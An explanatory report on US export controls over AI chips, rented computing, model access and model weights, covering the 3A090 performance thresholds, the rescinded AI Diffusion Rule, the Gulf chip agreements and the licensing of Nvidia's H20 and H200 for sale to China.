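# Open trade in AI chips and model access against technology transfer, distillation and weight theft

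## What is traded, what can leak, and how export law works

Export controls require a seller to get a government licence before sending certain goods, software or technology to certain places, people or uses. The United States long used them mainly for weapons and for civilian goods with military uses. Since October 2022 it has also applied them to the chips that companies use to train and run artificial intelligence, and it has widened and loosened those rules several times. Much of the world wants to buy Nvidia's chips, rent computing by the hour from American companies, and use models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Any of these sales can also give a rival AI capability, and American officials nearly always mean China when they speak of a rival.

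In its press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which writes and enforces these export rules, described the country as committed both to “promoting the global adoption of American technology for legitimate commercial purposes” and to keeping sensitive technology out of uses that threaten national security. Few people in the dispute reject either aim, but they disagree about which sales serve which, and the answer depends a good deal on exactly what is being traded.

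### Four things for sale

A chip is a physical object, and its buyer can run anything on it for as long as it works. Owning one does not let the buyer make another, since that takes the design files and one of the few factories able to manufacture from them. But the buyer can resell the chip, carry it over a border, or rent it to someone else without moving it. Diversion is when a lawfully sold chip ends up with a forbidden buyer, or in a forbidden place or use. Nvidia can refuse a bad customer spare parts and software updates, but it cannot get the chip back.

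With remote access, a customer rents a share of a data centre for an hour or a year and logs in from anywhere, without ever taking possession of the chips. A company that rents enough chips for long enough can train a model on them and download it, and closing the account afterwards does not get the model back. Preventing this therefore depends heavily on know-your-customer checks, in which the seller tries to establish who the customer is and who owns it. The law firm Wiley recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) concluded in 2009, and repeated in 2014, that selling computing capacity over a network fell outside its regulations. A data centre abroad could therefore serve customers to whom nobody could have shipped the chips without a licence. BIS narrowed that position in November 2026.

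Someone who pays for access to a model through an interface gets even less. The developer's servers process each request and return an answer, but the model's weights (the numbers learned in training, with which anyone could run the model) stay on those servers. The developer can monitor the traffic, refuse a request or cut a customer off. But customers can keep the answers they receive, and a competitor can collect answers in bulk and train its own model on them. This practice is called distillation, and it is unauthorised when the provider's terms forbid it. Wiley's alert describes the traditional BIS view that no export takes place when foreigners use software on an American server and cannot download it. In June 2026 the government nonetheless ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls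 Directive”* (2026) says the order was most likely issued under export law.

Handing over a model's weights gives away the most. The weights are a large file, and anyone who has it can run the model without the developer, retrain it, remove its safeguards and make further copies at almost no cost. No seller can recall it. Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The companies with the strongest models keep their weights secret, so the worry there is theft, which the owner may never notice because a thief who copies the file leaves the original in place. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put a licence requirement on the weights of certain closed models in January 2025, as part of its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). Four months later BIS announced that it would not enforce the framework, and according to Morrison Foerster's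 *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it removed the classification for weights from its list in November 2026.

These goods can partly substitute for one another, so blocking access to one raises the value of the others. A company that cannot buy chips can try to rent them. A company short of chips can save on training by distilling from someone else's model. Stolen weights would let it skip training altogether, though it would still need chips to run the model for many users.

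### The case for open trade

The best-known advocate of open trade is Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until he resigned on 12 November 2026, as PBS News reported that day in *What we know after Jensen Huang's resignation as Nvidia's CEO* (2026). The first argument for open trade is that sales of current chips pay for research on the next generation, so closing a market slows progress at home. In spring 2025 the government decided to require a licence for the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier rules. Nvidia then announced a charge of $5.5 billion, and its competitor AMD expected to lose $1.5 billion in revenue, as Fortune (2025) reported that May. A year later, 24/7 Wall St.'s *Nvidia* (2026) reported that Nvidia was forecasting quarterly revenue of about $78 billion, with none from data-centre computing in China. Both sides can use that forecast, because it shows that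 Nvidia is missing Chinese revenue but doing very well without it.

A second strand of the argument concerns the tools developers get used to. Developers write AI software for a particular "stack", meaning the chips and the programming tools and libraries that go with them. Nvidia's programming platform is CUDA, and Huawei, the Chinese electronics company, has built a competing one around its Ascend chips. People who learn CUDA write code for it, that code attracts more users, and the company behind the popular stack ends up setting the standards. On this reasoning, a Chinese engineer who builds on Nvidia chips strengthens the American position even while working for a Chinese firm. Huang told reporters in October 2025 that a policy which made America "lose half of the world's AI developers" would hurt it more in the long run, according to Malay Mail (2025). That same month, Fortune (2025)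 quoted him as saying that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had gone from 95% to zero. He has since extended the argument to open-source AI, as 24/7 Wall St. reported. If Chinese open models run best on American chips, everyone who downloads one has a reason to buy American chips.

A buyer that is refused chips may turn to another supplier. Culpium's *Steelmanning Trump's Backflip on Nvidia Sales to China* presents this argument from the position of ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, private companies that need the best tools they can get. If they cannot buy from Nvidia, they will order from Huawei or Cambricon, another Chinese chip designer, giving the Chinese suppliers money and demanding customers they would otherwise lack. Huang said in May 2026 that Huawei was “flourishing in our absence” and had begun exporting its technology to the rest of the world, as reported in Fox Business' *Nvidia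 CEO Jensen Huang warns China has ‘all the chips they need’*.

The worry that foreign suppliers will replace American ones predates Huawei's recent success. In a public comment on the first chip rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), a member of Congress relayed a constituent's prediction that foreign products, some of them Chinese, would replace the restricted American ones. BIS (2023) replied that it shared the concern about controls that put only American companies at a disadvantage. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* makes the general point that where foreign suppliers exist, a control may fail to keep the technology from its target and also harm American firms.

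A person can accept one part of this case without the rest. The revenue argument is about how fast American companies advance, and it would hold even if China had no chip industry. Whether Nvidia needs the money doesn't affect the argument about refused buyers, which is about how fast Chinese companies advance.

### The case for restriction

People who want tighter limits start with computing power. Training a leading model takes enormous numbers of advanced chips, and serving it to millions of users takes more. Research ideas spread through published papers and staff who change jobs, but chips are scarce, physical and countable, so a government that limits them can hope to limit the models too. BIS also gives a military reason, writing in its 2023 rule that models trained on advanced chips can improve the design and use of weapons of mass destruction, advanced weapons and surveillance systems,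 and that China wants such models to surpass the military capabilities of the United States and its allies. Morrison Foerster describes the purpose more broadly, as limiting the computing power Chinese companies can put into frontier models for both civilian and military uses.

The argument also depends on a lead being worth having, even if a rival catches up a year later. A country that is a year ahead can use the time to build defences, for instance, and if AI speeds up further research, a small lead may grow. Congress wrote a version of this view into the export statute, under which national security requires American leadership in science, technology, engineering and manufacturing. Scowcroft's *Export Controls Beyond Security* traces how officials since 2019 have moved from restrictions on single firms to broad ones meant to preserve a technological advantage over China. Huang also wants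 American leadership, but the camps disagree about whether selling lengthens or shortens the lead.

The remaining premise is that a government can later permit a sale it has refused, but cannot recover chips already sold. BIS used this reasoning when companies asked for longer notice of new rules, answering that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers acquire chipmaking tools and stockpile parts for future supercomputers. The argument is strongest for chips and weights, and weaker for rented computing and model access, which the seller can stop. Advocates of open trade can answer that refusing sales can also cause an irreversible loss, because developers who have rebuilt their software around Huawei's chips may have little reason to switch back.

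Much of the disagreement is about whether China can replace American chips with its own. Withholding American chips slows Chinese AI if Chinese manufacturers cannot produce enough good ones, but mostly moves the sale to Huawei if they can. The answer may change over time, which is one reason people who agree about the present state of Chinese chipmaking still disagree about policy.

### The statute, the list and the licence

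The American system has three branches, according to Cremean's *AI Export Controls* (2025). The Treasury Department runs sanctions, the State Department licenses weapons, and the Commerce Department licenses "dual-use" goods, ordinary commercial products that also have military, terrorist or police uses. AI chips fall to Commerce, whose authority comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Export Controls*, the act requires the president to control exports, reexports (shipments from one foreign country to another) and transfers inside a foreign country, whether Americans or foreigners carry them out. It also requires the commerce secretary to keep a list of controlled items and of foreign persons and end uses that threaten national security.

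BIS turns the statute into detailed rules, the Export Administration Regulations. Most agencies must publish a proposal and wait for comments before they issue a rule, but the statute lets BIS skip this step. BIS therefore tends to issue chip rules suddenly and correct them later.

An exporter has to work out what the item is, where it is going, who will use it and for what. The Commerce Control List gives each kind of controlled item a classification number. Advanced AI chips are 3A090, and computers that contain them are 4A090. As Cremean points out, an American product missing from the list can still need a licence if the regulations forbid the buyer or the intended use. BIS can also tell a company by private letter that a particular kind of transaction needs a licence. It has sent these “is informed” letters fairly regularly over sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according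 to Just Security.

Whether a licence requirement works as a ban depends largely on how officials review applications. They may presume approval, weigh each case on its merits, or presume denial, which means they refuse unless the applicant gives them a strong reason not to. Many companies see no point in applying under a presumption of denial. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved Nvidia's H200 and similar chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review for buyers in China, subject to conditions. The chips still needed a licence, but BIS expected about a hundred more applications a year, since companies are more likely to apply when refusal is not the starting point.

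Which presumption applies depends largely on the country. The regulations sort countries into groups, and the most important here is D:5, the countries under an American arms embargo. It includes China, which for these purposes includes Hong Kong, and the chip rules add Macau by name. Drafters of AI rules usually write “D:5” rather than “China”, so a rule about Chinese companies normally covers Russian and Iranian ones too. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) records that Cambodia left the group in February 2026, after the State Department had taken it off the embargo list.

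### Owners, foreign factories and foreign nationals

A rule based only on destination is easy to evade, because a Chinese company can take delivery at a subsidiary in another country. Since 2023 BIS has therefore also applied the presumption of denial to shipments anywhere in the world if the company receiving them, or its ultimate parent, is headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country. BIS kept this rule when it relaxed its treatment of the H200, with the odd result that an H200 shipped from the United States to a Chinese company in Shanghai could qualify for case-by-case review, while the same chip shipped to that company's data centre in Malaysia faced a presumption of denial.

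The United States also claims authority over goods that have never entered the country. This matters for AI because factories in Taiwan make most of Nvidia's advanced chips. Under the foreign direct product rule, an item made abroad can need an American licence if it is the direct product of certain American technology or software, or if it was made in a plant whose major equipment is such a product. For example, two German subsidiaries of the manufacturer Bosch sold Huawei sensors and automotive software made with equipment that was itself a direct product of American technology, according to Miller & Chevalier. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put the sales at about $72 million between September 2020 and September 2024, and Bosch agreed in June 2026 to pay a penalty of $36 million. The version of the rule for advanced computing applies to destinations worldwide, and BIS kept that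 scope when it rewrote other parts of its chip rules in November 2026.

Moving the last stage of production abroad does not necessarily free a product from US export rules either. Applied Materials, an American maker of chipmaking equipment, shifted some assembly and testing to South Korea after BIS restricted one of its customers. Its compliance staff reasoned that this work made the machines foreign products, but they were applying a customs-law test for country of origin that the export regulations do not contain. In February 2026 the company agreed to pay about $252 million, which was twice the value of the transactions and the statutory maximum.

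A transfer can count as an export without crossing a border. If an American chip company shows controlled design files to a Chinese engineer in its California office, the regulations treat this as an export to China, and the company needs the same licence it would need to send the files there. Lawyers call this a deemed export. The rule covers technology and source code, but it doesn't apply to permanent residents of the United States.

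The Entity List names foreign organisations, including Huawei, to which nobody may send controlled items without a licence. BIS added 143 names in 2025, by Miller & Chevalier's figures, and none in the first half of 2026. A listed organisation may get around the restrictions by trading under another name. Cadence, an American company that sells chip-design software, supplied a Chinese customer that was, according to BIS, an alias of the National University of Defense Technology, which was on the list. Cadence pleaded guilty, and the combined penalties and forfeitures came to $140 million.

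Subsidiaries are the other weak point. In September 2025 BIS published the Affiliates Rule, which extended the restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed organisations. It suspended the rule within weeks, during trade negotiations with China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension to 10 January 2027. Until then, a listed company's unlisted subsidiary does not automatically face the parent's restrictions.

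### The chip rules of 2022 and 2023

BIS issued its first controls on AI chips on 7 October 2022. It created the classification 3A090 and added restrictions on supercomputers and on equipment for making advanced chips. The stated purpose was to hold back China's military modernisation and surveillance. The rule cut Chinese buyers off from high-end chips such as Nvidia's A100 (Becher, 2025, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). Companies complained that they could calculate the performance limit in more than one way. BIS found that some chips below the limit were still useful for training advanced AI with military applications.

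The second rule, of October 2023, dealt with both complaints. BIS lowered the limits, extended the licence requirement to many more countries because of the risk of diversion, added the headquarters test, and defined a new measure of a chip's power, total processing performance or TPP:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

AI chips spend most of their time on one calculation, multiplying two numbers and adding a third. MacTOPS is the maximum number of these calculations, in trillions per second, that a chip could theoretically do. The formula multiplies by 2 because the industry counts the multiplication and the addition as two operations. Data sheets normally include this doubling, so in practice the score is the advertised speed multiplied by the bit length, which is the number of binary digits in each of the numbers multiplied. If a chip has several processing units, their scores are added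 together.

Many chips can skip over zeros in the data, which lets their makers advertise a much higher speed for “sparse” calculations. The rule requires the “dense” figure, measured without skipping. If a chip has different scores at different bit lengths, the highest score counts.

Nvidia's H100 and H200 each perform about 1,979 trillion dense 8-bit operations per second, which gives them a TPP of about 15,832 (1,979 × 8). At 16 bits they perform half as many operations per second on numbers twice as long, so their TPP is the same. The H20 performs about 296 trillion dense 8-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of about 2,368 (296 × 8), or about 15% of the H200's.

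If BIS had limited only TPP, a manufacturer could have sold smaller chips, each under the limit, and the customer could have bought more of them. BIS therefore added performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres (counting only the parts with modern, non-planar transistors). A data-centre chip falls under 3A090 if it meets the conditions in any row of this table.

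| Part of 3A090 | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| a.1 | 4,800 or more | any |
| a.2 | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| b.1 | 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 |
| b.2 | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to just under 5.92 |

The rules were milder for chips in the “b” rows, which a seller could ship to China after notifying BIS if officials raised no objection within 25 days. Chips neither designed nor marketed for data centres, such as chips for gaming computers, are exempt from 3A090 if their TPP is below 4,800.

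The H100 and H200 score more than three times the top limit. The H20 does not meet the criteria in any row. Its TPP is 32 points short of the 2,400 in row b.1. Its area is roughly the same as the H100's, about 814 square millimetres, so its density is about 2.9, a little under the 3.2 in row b.2. A chip with the same TPP but an area under 740 square millimetres would have needed a licence. Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, had no objection to chips like the H20. In remarks that Becher quotes, she said American firms “can, will and should sell AI chips” to China, so long as the best ones stayed with the United States and its allies.

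## The AI Diffusion Rule and the Gulf data-centre deals

Raimondo's remark dealt with China and America's allies, which leaves out most of the world. India, Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE), for instance, are neither close allies nor adversaries of the United States, and all three want large data centres. If American companies sell freely to such countries, China may end up using some of the chips, but if the companies sell too little, these countries may buy from China instead.

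In its last week in office, the Biden administration issued one set of export limits for the whole world, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. The Trump administration dropped the rule before companies had to comply, and has mostly dealt with the Gulf states one government at a time.

### Three groups of countries

The Bureau of Industry and Security published the rule on 15 January 2025. Sellers would need a licence to send the most powerful chips, those in the "a" rows of 3A090, to any country. BIS softened this with exceptions that depended on where the buyer and its ultimate parent were headquartered.

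Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025) describes the rule's three tiers of countries. The first was the United States and 18 partners, including Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, whose companies could buy almost without restriction. The third was Macau and the D:5 countries, where BIS kept its presumption of denial. The second was all other countries, including Switzerland, Israel, Singapore, Poland, India and the Gulf states. According to the law firm, Washington did not think any of the governments in this middle tier had yet adopted export controls on advanced chips like its own.

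Each country in the middle group got an allowance of 790 million TPP for the years 2025 to 2027. BIS would presume approval of licence applications until a country had used up its allowance, and presume denial after that. Buyers could also place small orders without a licence, up to 26.9 million TPP per buyer per calendar year. Dividing by the H100's score of 15,832 turns both figures into chips:

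790,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 49,900 H100s

26,900,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 1,700 H100s

Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) notes that chips too weak to fall under the controls, such as the H20, did not count against the allowance.

A buyer that wanted more could apply to become a "validated end user", a data-centre operator that BIS approves in advance so that its suppliers don't need a licence for each shipment. Companies from the first group could get this status once for the whole world, while others had to apply separately for each country where they wanted to build.

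| Route | Who could use it | Limit, in H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders | Any single buyer in the middle group | About 1,700 a year, outside the country allowance |
| Country allowance | All licensed buyers in one country together | About 49,900 for 2025–2027 |
| Agreement between governments | Countries that aligned their export controls and security with Washington's | About 100,000 |
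| National validated end user | A company from outside the embargoed countries, for one country at a time | 100,000 by the end of 2025, 270,000 by the end of 2026, 320,000 by the end of 2027 |
| Universal validated end user | A company from the first group | 7% of the company's computing power in any one middle-group country, 25% outside the first group in total |

American companies with universal status also had to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States. An American cloud company that owned the equivalent of a million H100s would have had to keep at least 500,000 there, and could have put up to 250,000 outside the first group, including up to 70,000 in Malaysia. Gibson Dunn found no precedent in the export regulations for telling companies where to keep their computing power.

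The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set the national limits so that an approved company's cluster would stay about 12 months, or one generation of chips, behind what was needed to train the most advanced models. Approval also depended on a long list of safeguards covering ownership, staff, suppliers and the building. BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) includes FedRAMP High, a demanding American standard for government cloud services, among them. The exceptions also banned renting out computing power to Chinese customers, and a separate part of the rule controlled model weights.

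The small-order exemption could have undermined the country allowances. Thirty buyers in one country, each ordering the maximum, could have imported slightly more in one year than the country's three-year allowance. BIS counted all of a buyer's orders together, even if they came from different exporters, but a smuggler with several companies would have had a separate exemption for each.

### Objections from partners and industry

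Much of the anger was about which group each country was placed in. The rule split the European Union, with Germany and Spain in the first group and Poland, Greece and Portugal in the middle one. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, predicted that Poland and the Baltic states would bitterly resent their placement after supporting American security policy. It also warned that countries which had tolerated American export controls aimed at China might feel differently once the controls applied to them.

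Malaysia had more practical reasons to object. Its data-centre capacity was on course to grow from 100 megawatts in 2023 to about 3,500 in 2027, according to figures that CSIS took from the research firm SemiAnalysis. Oracle, the American software and cloud company, planned to invest $6.5 billion there and would probably have exceeded the 7% limit. But the same figures showed that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, was expected to lease 628 megawatts in Malaysia by 2027, nearly a fifth of the projected total, which helps to explain why BIS was worried.

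CSIS also objected that the allowances would tighten as chips improved. It calculated that an allowance of 50,000 H100s would cover about 22,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips or 13,200 of the later GB300s. The total computing power would be the same, but a country would fall behind the first group, whose companies could keep buying more. BIS wanted such a gap, at least for the largest clusters, but it was the main objection for a country that hoped to train its own leading models.

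The rule's defenders could reply that the limits would affect very few buyers. According to the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the overwhelming majority of chip orders fell below the 1,700 threshold, especially those from universities and hospitals. Buyers in parts of the Middle East and Central Asia even gained, because they had previously needed a licence for any controlled chip and could now place small orders without one. There was also no obvious Chinese alternative in early 2025, when CSIS judged Huawei to be one or two generations behind in both chip performance and manufacturing.

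Another defence was that the United States and its closest partners already had more than three-quarters of the world's AI data-centre capacity, so the rule took little away from countries that had never been serious contenders. CSIS replied that countries would resent being forbidden to compete, even if they were unlikely to win. They might jointly develop less advanced chips and software of their own, or build on open-weight models, which the rule did not restrict and which Chinese companies were releasing in quantity. CSIS conceded that these risks might be acceptable to someone who expected artificial general intelligence within two or three years. A lead of one generation is worth much more if the next generation of AI matters more than any other, while people who expect slower progress have more reason to worry about losing customers for decades.

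So the limits probably offended most countries more than they would have reduced their supply of chips. Perhaps half a dozen places with plans for large data centres would have been constrained, but those were also the places where American companies most wanted to sell.

### Non-enforcement and the question of Chinese subsidiaries

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies were due to start complying, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime. The decision meant dropping the limits on how many American chips a country could buy. BIS said the rule would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by “downgrading them to second-tier status,” according to Kharon, a research firm that tracks sanctions and export controls. On the same day BIS tried to discourage buyers from choosing Chinese chips instead. It warned companies that using advanced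 Chinese chips, including Huawei's Ascend, could violate American export controls and lead to fines or prison, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips* reports.

However, a press release cannot remove a regulation, and the text stayed on the books for another eighteen months. In November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office, the audit agency of Congress, whether the announcement was a rule, which BIS would have had to submit to Congress. The office decided in May 2026 that it was. The decision had little practical effect because the office cannot make BIS enforce anything. Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026), in *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*, still thought it added to the confusion.

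The more serious confusion concerned foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. Since November 2023, sellers had needed a licence to export chips such as the H100 to these subsidiaries, because their parent companies were in China. In January 2025 BIS moved this requirement, for the most powerful chips, into the section of the regulations that held the new worldwide requirement. Four months later it announced that it would not enforce the worldwide requirement. In late 2025, a seller of H100s could read this to mean that the old requirement had gone too, at least for subsidiaries in countries like Malaysia, where sales to other buyers had needed no licence before 2025.

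The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rejected that reading on 31 May 2026. *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) explained that the license requirement for companies with a parent in Macau or a D:5 country predated the Diffusion Rule and still applied everywhere outside the United States, so the promise not to enforce covered only other buyers.

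The guidance settled less about chips already delivered. BIS told "bona fide" data-centre operators that they could keep using and servicing theirs until further notice but, as Rosenbaum and Levitt observe, did not define "bona fide". It also pointed readers to the procedure for voluntarily disclosing violations, which Greenberg Traurig's *‘Enforcement Pause’ Has Limits* took as a possible sign of tougher enforcement. BIS insisted that the law had never changed, but exporters had gone a year without a clear public answer about sales to Chinese companies abroad, which were among the sales the controls most needed to stop.

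The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) formally repealed most of the Diffusion Rule on 19 November 2026 in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), and noted that it had never enforced the rule. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS restored the earlier licence requirements by country group, which cover much of the Middle East and Central Asia, and kept an exception for companies that need controlled chips to develop or manufacture chips. The new rule also requires licences for five more countries, including Malaysia and Brazil, because of the risk of diversion. Since nobody ever had to comply with the country allowances, the predictions of resentment and the hopes of tighter security remain untested.

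### The Gulf agreements

President Trump visited the Gulf the week BIS dropped the rule. During the trip, the United States and the UAE announced a plan for an AI campus in Abu Dhabi with five gigawatts of capacity, more than Malaysia's projected total for 2027. Saudi Arabia had just launched Humain, an AI company owned by its sovereign wealth fund, and Humain agreed to buy large numbers of Nvidia chips. The chips still needed export licences because BIS had brought both countries under its chip controls in 2023, so the US government could decide how fast they arrived.

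The US largely lifted this requirement for the UAE in July 2026. Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, reported that the UAE's government and approved companies could now get advanced chips and servers without a licence. The approved companies include G42 (the Abu Dhabi technology group behind the campus), its cloud business Core42, and American companies operating in the country, such as Amazon and xAI. The Commerce Department also loosened its controls on exports of military equipment, commercial satellites and spacecraft to the UAE.

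The department's published reasons had little to do with AI. It cited decades of cooperation against Iran and its allies, the UAE's part in the American and Israeli campaign against Iran that began in February 2026, the UAE's trade with the United States, and more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment there. The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war with expanded access* presented the chips as a reward for help in the war.

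*The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2026) objected that it was unclear what the United States had received in return. Help in a war already under way is a real benefit, but it gives no assurance about who will use the chips. According to *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security* (Combs, 2026), Talal Al Kaissi, the chief executive of Core42, called some of the commentary on the decision inaccurate and argued that the change would strengthen AI security. Al Kaissi has an obvious interest in the matter, but a company with so much to lose if Washington reversed the decision would plausibly guard its chips carefully.

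Saudi Arabia was not part of the July change. In October 2026 Humain expanded its arrangement with Nvidia by 84 megawatts, of which 50, or about 60%, were for an American customer that it did not name, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). That customer would use Saudi land and electricity instead of having to find power at home, leaving Saudi Arabia with less computing for its own use than the 84-megawatt total suggests.

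Qatar has followed with its own arrangement, which allows it to import up to 300,000 AI chips through 2028, according to iFynx's *Qatar’s 300,000 AI Chips* (2026), a blog post by a software agency. The post adds that the US government has not published some of the details. Qai, a Qatari AI company, would get 100,000 of the chips, and American-run data centres would get the other 200,000. If the figure is right, the total is six times the number of H100s in the basic allowance Qatar would have had under the Diffusion Rule, and the difference in computing power would be larger if Qatar buys newer chips. The comparison understates a little what the old rule allowed, because American cloud companies and an approved Qatari company could have imported chips on top of the allowance.

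By late 2026 the Gulf states had gained permissions and contracts, but there was much less public information about how many chips were running. The war with Iran had raised doubts about putting expensive equipment within range of Iranian missiles. *AI plans 'have not changed' in Middle East despite Iran conflict* (Combs, 2026) reported that Nvidia's Ruth Berry said in October that the company's plans for the region were unchanged. Huang resigned a month later, and *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk* (Hancock, 2026) described the turmoil at Nvidia as a threat to both the Abu Dhabi campus and the Saudi plans. Both articles show how far the Gulf's plans depend on a single supplier, though neither describes a cancelled project.

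### The American AI Exports Program

The Trump administration also wants to sell American AI as a package. An executive order of July 2025 created the American AI Exports Program, which the Commerce Department launched that October. Baker Botts' *U.S. Launches American AI Exports Program* explains that the department will choose and promote "full-stack" packages, hoping to make other countries less dependent on AI from America's adversaries. The order lists five parts: chips with the data centres and cloud services around them, systems for preparing data, AI models, security measures, and applications for uses such as health care or farming. Participating companies must still comply with export controls.

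The U.S. Department of Commerce (2026) accepted proposals from 1 April to 30 June 2026. It planned to check that each proposal was complete within 14 business days and to decide within another 60 days. A complete proposal filed on the last day should have had an answer by about 19 September. The programme is a form of marketing and does not set how many chips a country may have, so it could have operated as well alongside the Diffusion Rule as alongside the Gulf deals.

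### Winning third countries

Biden's White House wanted the world's AI to run “on American rails”, and Trump's export programme has much the same purpose, although the two administrations disagreed over the rule. The reasoning applies Huang's argument about developers' tools to whole countries, with the further advantage that the supplier can insist on security rules.

How well this works depends on which part of the technology a country is buying. In *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (2026), Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues at Rhodium Group rated the G7 countries and their partners as dominant in semiconductors, cloud infrastructure and digital services, and equal to China in AI models. They rated China as dominant in raw materials and connected devices, and ahead in energy. A country that wants the best chips therefore still has good reason to buy American ones, but it can run Chinese models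 on them and buy Chinese equipment for much of the rest.

A buyer that cannot get more American chips, or does not know whether it will get any, is the most likely to try Huawei. Under the Diffusion Rule, that buyer would have been a country that had used up its allowance and had no company able to win approval for more. Bilateral deals satisfy the favoured buyers but leave the others waiting for a deal that may never come. A Gulf monarchy can offer Washington investment and military help that a poorer country cannot, whereas the rule would have given both the same basic allowance. The deals could therefore shift interest in Chinese chips from rich countries to poorer ones.

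In principle, a general rule is also easier to plan around. BIS said the three-year allowances would give the industry predictability, and an investor could have read the numbers before buying land. But BIS gave no figures for the years after 2027, and the next administration abandoned the rule after four months. The UAE's new status may prove no more durable, because an American administration can make or undo either arrangement without Congress.

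Deals do give Washington more to bargain with, since it can ask each government for whatever matters most at the time. But the bargaining may then move away from chips, as it seems to have done with the UAE. Under the Diffusion Rule, by contrast, a government could double its country's allowance only by aligning its export controls, technology security and clean-energy efforts with Washington's, so most of the conditions addressed the risk itself. Once a buyer has licence-free access, Washington's main remaining threat is to withdraw that access, since it cannot recover chips already delivered. BIS made that threat in its November 2026 rule, warning that it might downgrade the export status of countries that tolerate evasion.

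Diversion is the hardest of these matters to judge. The Diffusion Rule would have spread limited numbers of chips over many countries, leaving fewer spare chips to smuggle but many small buyers for BIS to watch. The Gulf deals put very large numbers of chips into a few sites with well-known operators, where a missing rack is easier to notice. Smuggling may matter less at such sites than who rents the computers.

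## Selling Nvidia's H20 and H200 chips to China

Washington has not offered Nvidia's newest chips to Chinese buyers, so the dispute over China has been about older or weaker ones. Between April and December 2025, the Trump administration stopped sales of the H20, let them resume in return for a share of the revenue, and then agreed to allow sales of the H200, which has more than six times the H20's processing power.

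### From the H20 to the H200

Nvidia had designed the H20 to fall just outside the October 2023 export limits, so BIS could not block it under the existing classification. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia directly that it needed a licence to send China the H20, or any other chip that matched its memory or interconnect bandwidth. Memory bandwidth is the speed at which a chip reads its own memory, and interconnect bandwidth is the speed at which it exchanges data with other chips. The H20 has high bandwidth of both kinds, and officials feared that it could end up in a Chinese supercomputer. The licence requirement led to the $5.5 billion charge that Nvidia announced that spring.

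The halt lasted three months. In July, after Huang lobbied at the White House and visited Beijing, the administration assured Nvidia that it could resume sales, and AMD got clearance to sell its comparable MI308. The administration then announced that it would take 15% of the revenue, which Becher calls unprecedented. It probably collected little that autumn, because Beijing was discouraging Chinese companies from buying. By October, Huang put Nvidia's share of the Chinese market at zero.

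Trump met the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, in South Korea that month. According to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026), Trump said afterwards that they had discussed Chinese purchases of American chips, but not Nvidia's most advanced chips, called Blackwell. In December he announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if the United States received 25% of the proceeds. The H200 belongs to the Hopper generation, one behind Blackwell.

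### What the January 2026 rule requires

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) turned the announcement into a regulation on 15 January 2026. The rule covers chips that were already on sale in the United States and have a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. BIS gives Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. The MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900. Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell chip, has a TPP of about 36,000 and remains subject to the presumption of denial.

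To get case-by-case review, an exporter must file a set of certifications with its application. Applications without them still face the presumption of denial, and meeting every condition does not guarantee a licence. The chips must also be exported from the United States. Because they are made in Taiwan, they have to be shipped to the United States before going to China.

Some of the conditions protect American customers. The exporter must show that sales to China will not delay any existing or new American order for its advanced chips, and that factories will not divert capacity they would otherwise use to make similar or better chips for American users. Nvidia could easily meet the second condition with chips already in stock. Meeting it with newly made chips would be harder, because the same manufacturer makes the H200 and Blackwell chips using closely related processes, and someone has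 to judge what the factory would otherwise have made.

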